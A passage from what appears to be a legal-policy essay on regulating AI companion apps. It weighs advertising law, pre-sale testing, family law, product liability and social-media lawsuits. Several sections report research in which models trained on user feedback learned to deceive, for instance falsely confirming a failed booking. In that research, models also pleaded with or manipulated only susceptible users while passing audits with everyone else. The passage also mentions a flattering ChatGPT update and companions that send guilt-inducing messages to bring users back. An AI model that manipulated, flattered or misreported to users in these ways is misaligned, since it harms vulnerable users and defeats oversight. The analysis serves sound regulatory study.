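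The fourth clause reaches furthest into protected speech, since it would even forbid a companion to voice a frightened dragon in a bedtime story. FIRE objects that a similar proposal, a ban on training chatbots to give "emotional support", regulates tone and is vague. After *Brown*, a state would need strong proof that simulated emotion itself harms minors, but the trial of relationship-seeking models tested only adults. A state could more safely forbid a companion to deny being an AI when a child sincerely asks, since the denial is a false statement about the product.

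A legislature that still wants the fourth clause should keep it separate from the others. When the courts struck down California's rule on like counts, the rest of the law survived because it still made sense without that rule and included a provision preserving the remaining parts.

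## Where advertising law stops and what other law can add

Even if courts uphold an AI notice and a ban on advertising to minors, these rules would do little for a 30-year-old who knows she is talking to software, has never paid for anything and keeps failing to delete the app. Scholars and campaigners have proposed other legal models that might help her, from drug approval to family law, but each requires its own kind of proof.

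### Where the comparison with advertising is weakest

A companion that never mentions a purchase may not be promoting anything. Arguably, though, it promotes its own continued use, which the company turns into money through credits or advertisements. European consumer law partly supports this view, since the Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. The argument is strongest for apps that earn by the minute, message or visit, and weakest for those that charge a flat subscription. It could also cover too much, because television series end episodes on cliffhangers to keep people watching.

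Inspectors also have no fixed text to examine. The FCC could replay the Hot Wheels commercial, but an AI companion writes each reply privately for one person and may never repeat it. Like a food inspector at a factory, a regulator can test samples and check the process that produces them, including the system prompt and the training target. Making companies store every conversation would give inspectors more to read, but it would also create intimate records that a bankrupt company might sell. A record-keeping rule should therefore require companies to keep prompts, training targets and test results for several years, but conversations only briefly.

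Advertising cases often end in refunds, but a company cannot refund a year of attachment to an AI companion. Still, several advertising precedents, including the FCC's subliminal policy and the Spider-Man vitamin order, did not depend on anyone having made a bad purchase. A legislature can likewise forbid a practice without measuring each user's loss, though it may still have to convince a court that the practice does real harm.

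Most of the useful precedents protect children, but many companion users are adults, who are entitled to spend their time as they like. Some seem to benefit. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* notes that New York's Office for the Aging gives older people AI companions for free, and that users report good experiences. Adult freedom is a strong objection to banning AI companions, but a much weaker one to barring apps from pressing users to stay after they say goodbye, because that rule enforces a choice the adult has already made.

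Disclosure, advertising law's usual remedy, may do little to weaken a user's bond with a companion. Huntington writes that companions are "just algorithms, but people experience the relationships as real", so most users would learn nothing new from another reminder. FTC staff met a similar problem with young children in KidVid, and the host-selling rule avoids it by separating the character from the sale instead of labelling the pitch. Disclosure can still help investigators and parents, who could learn from a published training target what the company rewards, even if publishing it made no difference to someone in love with the character.

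### Manipulation that nobody intended

An advertiser writes a slogan, approves it and pays to run it. A companion company may do none of this when its model sends a manipulative reply, because the model can learn from users' reactions to produce such replies.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and used approval from simulated users as the reward. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. One that handled bookings learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

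Training can favour a companion that pleads only with susceptible users to stay. Suppose 60% of an app's users come back the day after a plain goodbye. Pleading annoys most users and cuts their return rate to 50%, but it raises the rate to 90% among the 2% who are susceptible.

| What the model does | Calculation | Users who return the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Says a plain goodbye to everyone | 60% of all users | 60% |
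| Pleads with everyone | 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 90% | 50.8% |
| Pleads only with susceptible users | 0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 90% | 60.6% |

A companion that pleads with everyone loses users, so a company that compared it with a polite version would keep the polite one. A model that can tell which users to plead with scores higher than either version, and training will tend to produce that strategy if the conversations give enough clues. The gain is only 0.6 percentage points, but 2% of a platform's 12 million users is 240,000 people.

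Audits have to allow for models that manipulate only susceptible users. An investigator whose 200 scripted users all sounded cheerful might find no manipulation, even if every susceptible user received pleading replies. The narrower rule on goodbyes also needs correcting. It gives companies a defence when fewer than 1% of replies break the rule, so a model could pass even if the most susceptible 0.5% of users received pleading replies every time. Companies should have to stay below the limit in separate tests with simulated users who are lonely or dependent.

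The 2024 experiments used simulated users and a small model, so they show what training can produce but not how often this happens in commercial products. A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery.

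Optimizing a companion for star ratings is no safer than optimizing it for retention if people enjoy being flattered. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, even though those answers left them less willing to repair a quarrel with another person. A law requiring companies to add safety training would not be enough either. Williams and colleagues tried adding it, and also tried using another model to filter out bad replies during training. These measures helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

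Neither an FTC deception case nor the EU's ban on manipulative AI depends on intent. In a negligence case, the court asks whether a careful company would have foreseen the danger. The 2024 results are public, so a company that trains its AI on user retention would struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted the outcome.

### Testing companions before sale

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes regulating companions as a threat to public health. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a drug or medical device is safe and effective before anyone may sell it, but this requirement does not cover software unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein, a law professor, objects to this difference and would base regulation on a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intention. Before launching a companion, a company would have to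 show that the product has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. The regulator no longer has to obtain the company's logs and use them to prove an injury, because the company must produce the evidence if it wants to put its product on the market. The approach also addresses competition. Bernstein argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive loses users to rivals that do not, so only a minimum standard for all companies will change the product. The rules could apply even if users are adults or the company sells them nothing, since safety rules for drugs do not depend on either point.

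However, testing takes about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). A companion company may change its model every few weeks, and a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Trials before sale would also miss the rare disasters that have caused the most alarm. Suppose one teenager in 10,000 suffers a grave injury in a year without a companion and two in 10,000 do with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, by the same formula used to compare two apps, a trial would need

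7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

teenagers in each group, for a year. A realistic trial could measure sleep, dependence or time with friends, and the agency would have to decide how much of a change was unacceptable.

Bernstein partly answers this by treating recall as the more urgent tool, since many companions are already on sale. Most recalls of drugs, devices and cars are voluntary, but she argues that the power to order them encourages companies to test more carefully. She also describes proposed bans on companions for minors, such as the federal GUARD Act, as recalls that last until companies make their products safe. Calling the bans recalls may calm some opponents, but it would not change much in court, because a recall normally follows evidence about a particular product, while the GUARD Act would remove a whole category from one age group. If a companion's output is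 speech, a duty to obtain official approval before launch would be even harder to defend, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak.

AI companions cannot explain most of the fall in the time young people spend with friends in person, which Bernstein cites in claiming that companions accelerate the loneliness crisis. Among people aged 15 to 24, that time fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. But the Surgeon General's advisory on loneliness puts it at about 40 minutes in 2020, before companions were in wide use.

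### Borrowing from family law

Family law focuses on relationships, which advertising law mostly ignores. Huntington argues that, contrary to common belief, close relationships are the state's business. Family law already supports relationships that help people flourish and intervenes in abusive or neglectful ones, because both kinds affect the rest of society. She argues that the same interests justify regulating AI companions, even though the affection is one-sided, because users' attachment leaves them open to exploitation.

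Unlike the advertising precedents, this gives a legislature a reason to care about a free companion that makes no false claims. It also suggests where to intervene. Family law often tries to correct an imbalance of power between two people, and Huntington sees a similar one between a user and the company that controls the companion. Because mental-health professionals are expected to have a licence, she would not let a company market a companion as a therapist without some comparable check. She expects states to act more readily than Congress, and the public to accept rules for minors more easily than rules for adults.

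Family law's main weakness here is that its remedies assume two people. A judge can order a violent husband to stay away from his wife, but a chatbot cannot obey or defy an order, and the company behind it has no family relationship with the user. Family law also leaves most adults free to stay in unhappy relationships. It is therefore more useful for explaining why a state should write a new law than for deciding cases under existing ones. Its most useful lesson may come from divorce, since the law lets a person leave a marriage without the other spouse's agreement.

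### Lessons from social media

Social-media regulation offers a larger body of recent experience. *Governing AI Companionship* (Wu, 2026) finds that age restrictions and notice-and-takedown, under which a platform removes material after someone reports it, could work against harmful content from companions if the technology is good enough to enforce them. Wu expects lawsuits and antitrust measures to help with addictive design, but finds the effect of legislation uncertain.

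Takedown rules work better for characters than for individual replies. A platform can remove a user-made character that threatens suicide when people leave, but a reply has already affected the user by the time anyone reports it. If Bernstein is right about competition, antitrust is also less promising than it looks, because more rivals would give each company more reason to hold on to its users, even though they would make it easier to leave a clingy companion. Wu acknowledges that social-media law has never handled some of these problems, including the social power that companion companies could accumulate.

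The comparison is most useful for litigation, because lawyers suing social-media companies have already had to prove that a product's design hurt someone.

### Product liability and a duty of care

Product liability lets an injured person sue over a defective product. In many American states, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Some states ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff suing over a companion's pleas when users say goodbye could point to Flourish as the alternative design. Strict liability also suits manipulation learned in training, because it depends on the product's condition and not on anyone's intent at the company.

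Courts have traditionally applied product-liability law to physical goods, and a company will argue that its chatbot provides a service or expresses ideas. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway let the product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. Under that distinction, a missing age check is easily classed as a defect, and a character's opinion about death as expression. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay is harder to classify, so a plaintiff would do better to challenge the company's decision to train the chatbot for user retention than the words that training produced.

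A duty of care sets a standard for the company's conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) asks Congress to require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for child safety and publish the results. The advocacy group argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to abandon, and that teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards when the large companies improve theirs. Its best example is ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group thinks a required risk assessment would probably have revealed the failure before release.

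The proposal combines prevention with a right to go to court, and its general wording would cover features that no legislator has thought of yet. That wording is also its main weakness, because companies can't know in advance whether a jury will find their precautions sufficient. They already face this uncertainty in the ten states that require some form of reasonable precaution for minors. Both kinds of claim also require an injury that a court recognises, so the 30-year-old who has lost a year of evenings would probably recover nothing under either.

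### What injury suits have achieved

Families have obtained money from AI companion companies but no verdict. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. A settlement may help a family a great deal, but it leaves other families without a ruling on whether the product was defective, and usually without the internal documents that a trial would have made public.

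The social-media cases have gone further.

| Case | Who sued | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, March 2026 | A state | Jury set a penalty of $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube, March 2026 | A 20-year-old woman | $3 million in damages, plus $3 million recommended as punishment | Judge refused a new trial in June; both companies appealed in July |
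| 29 states against Meta, August 2026 | States | $17.1 billion settlement during the trial | Judge approved it |
| Second Los Angeles trial, autumn 2026 | Young users | Meta and Snap settled during jury selection | No verdict |

According to K.G.M., an addiction to social media that began in her childhood made her mental health worse. The platforms could normally rely on Section 230, so her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her. That standard does not require a product to be the only cause, which matters for AI companions because a lonely teenager will usually have other troubles too. Meta responds that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

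The verdict is one jury's view of one person's evidence, and an appeals court could still reject the theory behind it. Meta and YouTube have both appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The next Los Angeles trial might have shown whether another jury would agree, but Meta settled on October 30 (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled with two plaintiffs three days later (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Meta and Snap seem to have been unwilling to risk a second jury, though companies settle for many reasons.

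The states obtained by far the largest sum, and they were not suing for personal injury. They claimed that Meta had hidden social media's harms to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, which is close to a traditional deception case. The settlement also requires new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, according to Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in teen social media addiction* (2026). A state that finds a companion company's internal research on dependence might therefore do better with consumer-protection law than with the newer theories.

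Meta can pay such sums, but most companion companies cannot. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bid and Disney's licence would together bring in about $44.7 million in cash, less than the debt even before bankruptcy costs. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, the buyer can run the service without inheriting the old lawsuits. A family with an unpaid claim will then have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds, or seek payment from insurance or another defendant. A law that relies on injury suits should therefore require companion companies to carry insurance.

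The lawsuits against Character.AI plausibly contributed to its decision in 2025 to end open-ended chats for minors, although regulators were pressing it at the same time. Their role in its bankruptcy is less clear. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", but the company was also spending more on computing than it earned.

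### A sad message after a day away

Suppose a free companion sends this notification to a user who has been away for a day: "I waited for you all day. Did I do something wrong?" The message sells nothing, and no employee wrote it. The model learned to send such messages because they brought people back. Companies want this effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that leaked documents show Meta trained chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

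| Body of law | Does it cover the message? | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal-advertising rules | No | The user can see the message, and the app is not a broadcaster |
| A host-selling rule for companions | Only if the character promotes a purchase | The promotion and the company's financial interest |
| Section 5, deception | Possibly | The message misled reasonable users about something that affected their choices |
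| Section 5, unfairness | Only with serious harm | Substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| EU unfair-practices directive | Probably | Undue influence that significantly impaired the user's freedom to stay away |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Possibly | A manipulative technique or exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour and significant harm |
| New York's 2026 law | Probably, for minors | The companion made an emotional appeal during an interaction |
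| Product liability | Only after an injury | A defect, a recognised injury and a causal link between them |
| A statutory duty of care for minors | Yes, if Congress passes one | The company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm |
| Approval before sale | Yes, if a legislature adopts it | The company would have to prove that the companion was safe |
| Family law | Not directly | No existing claim fits, though its principles could support a new statute |

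The message is literally false, because the companion did not wait. A deception case would still be difficult if the user is an adult who knows that, but more promising if the user is a 12-year-old who may believe she has hurt a friend. New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors requires no evidence of belief or injury, but it applies to what a companion does "at any point during" an interaction. A company could argue that a notification sent to someone who has been away for a day comes before the interaction, and the attorney general would answer that the notification starts it.

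An adult in the United States has poor legal options unless the messages contributed to a grave injury. Even then, the plaintiff would have to separate the effect of the messages from that of everything else in the relationship with the companion. The company's own tests could help if it had sent sad messages to one random group of users and none to another, and had recorded both groups' sleep or spending.

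A legislature could avoid most of these questions by requiring companion apps to keep characters' unprompted messages off until the user asks for them. The rule would apply to cheerful messages as well as sad ones, and adults could still choose to receive them. It would carry some of the same legal risk as California's blocked limits on notifications, but it would cost little to enforce. An inspector could open an account, leave it alone for a day and check whether the character had sent any messages.
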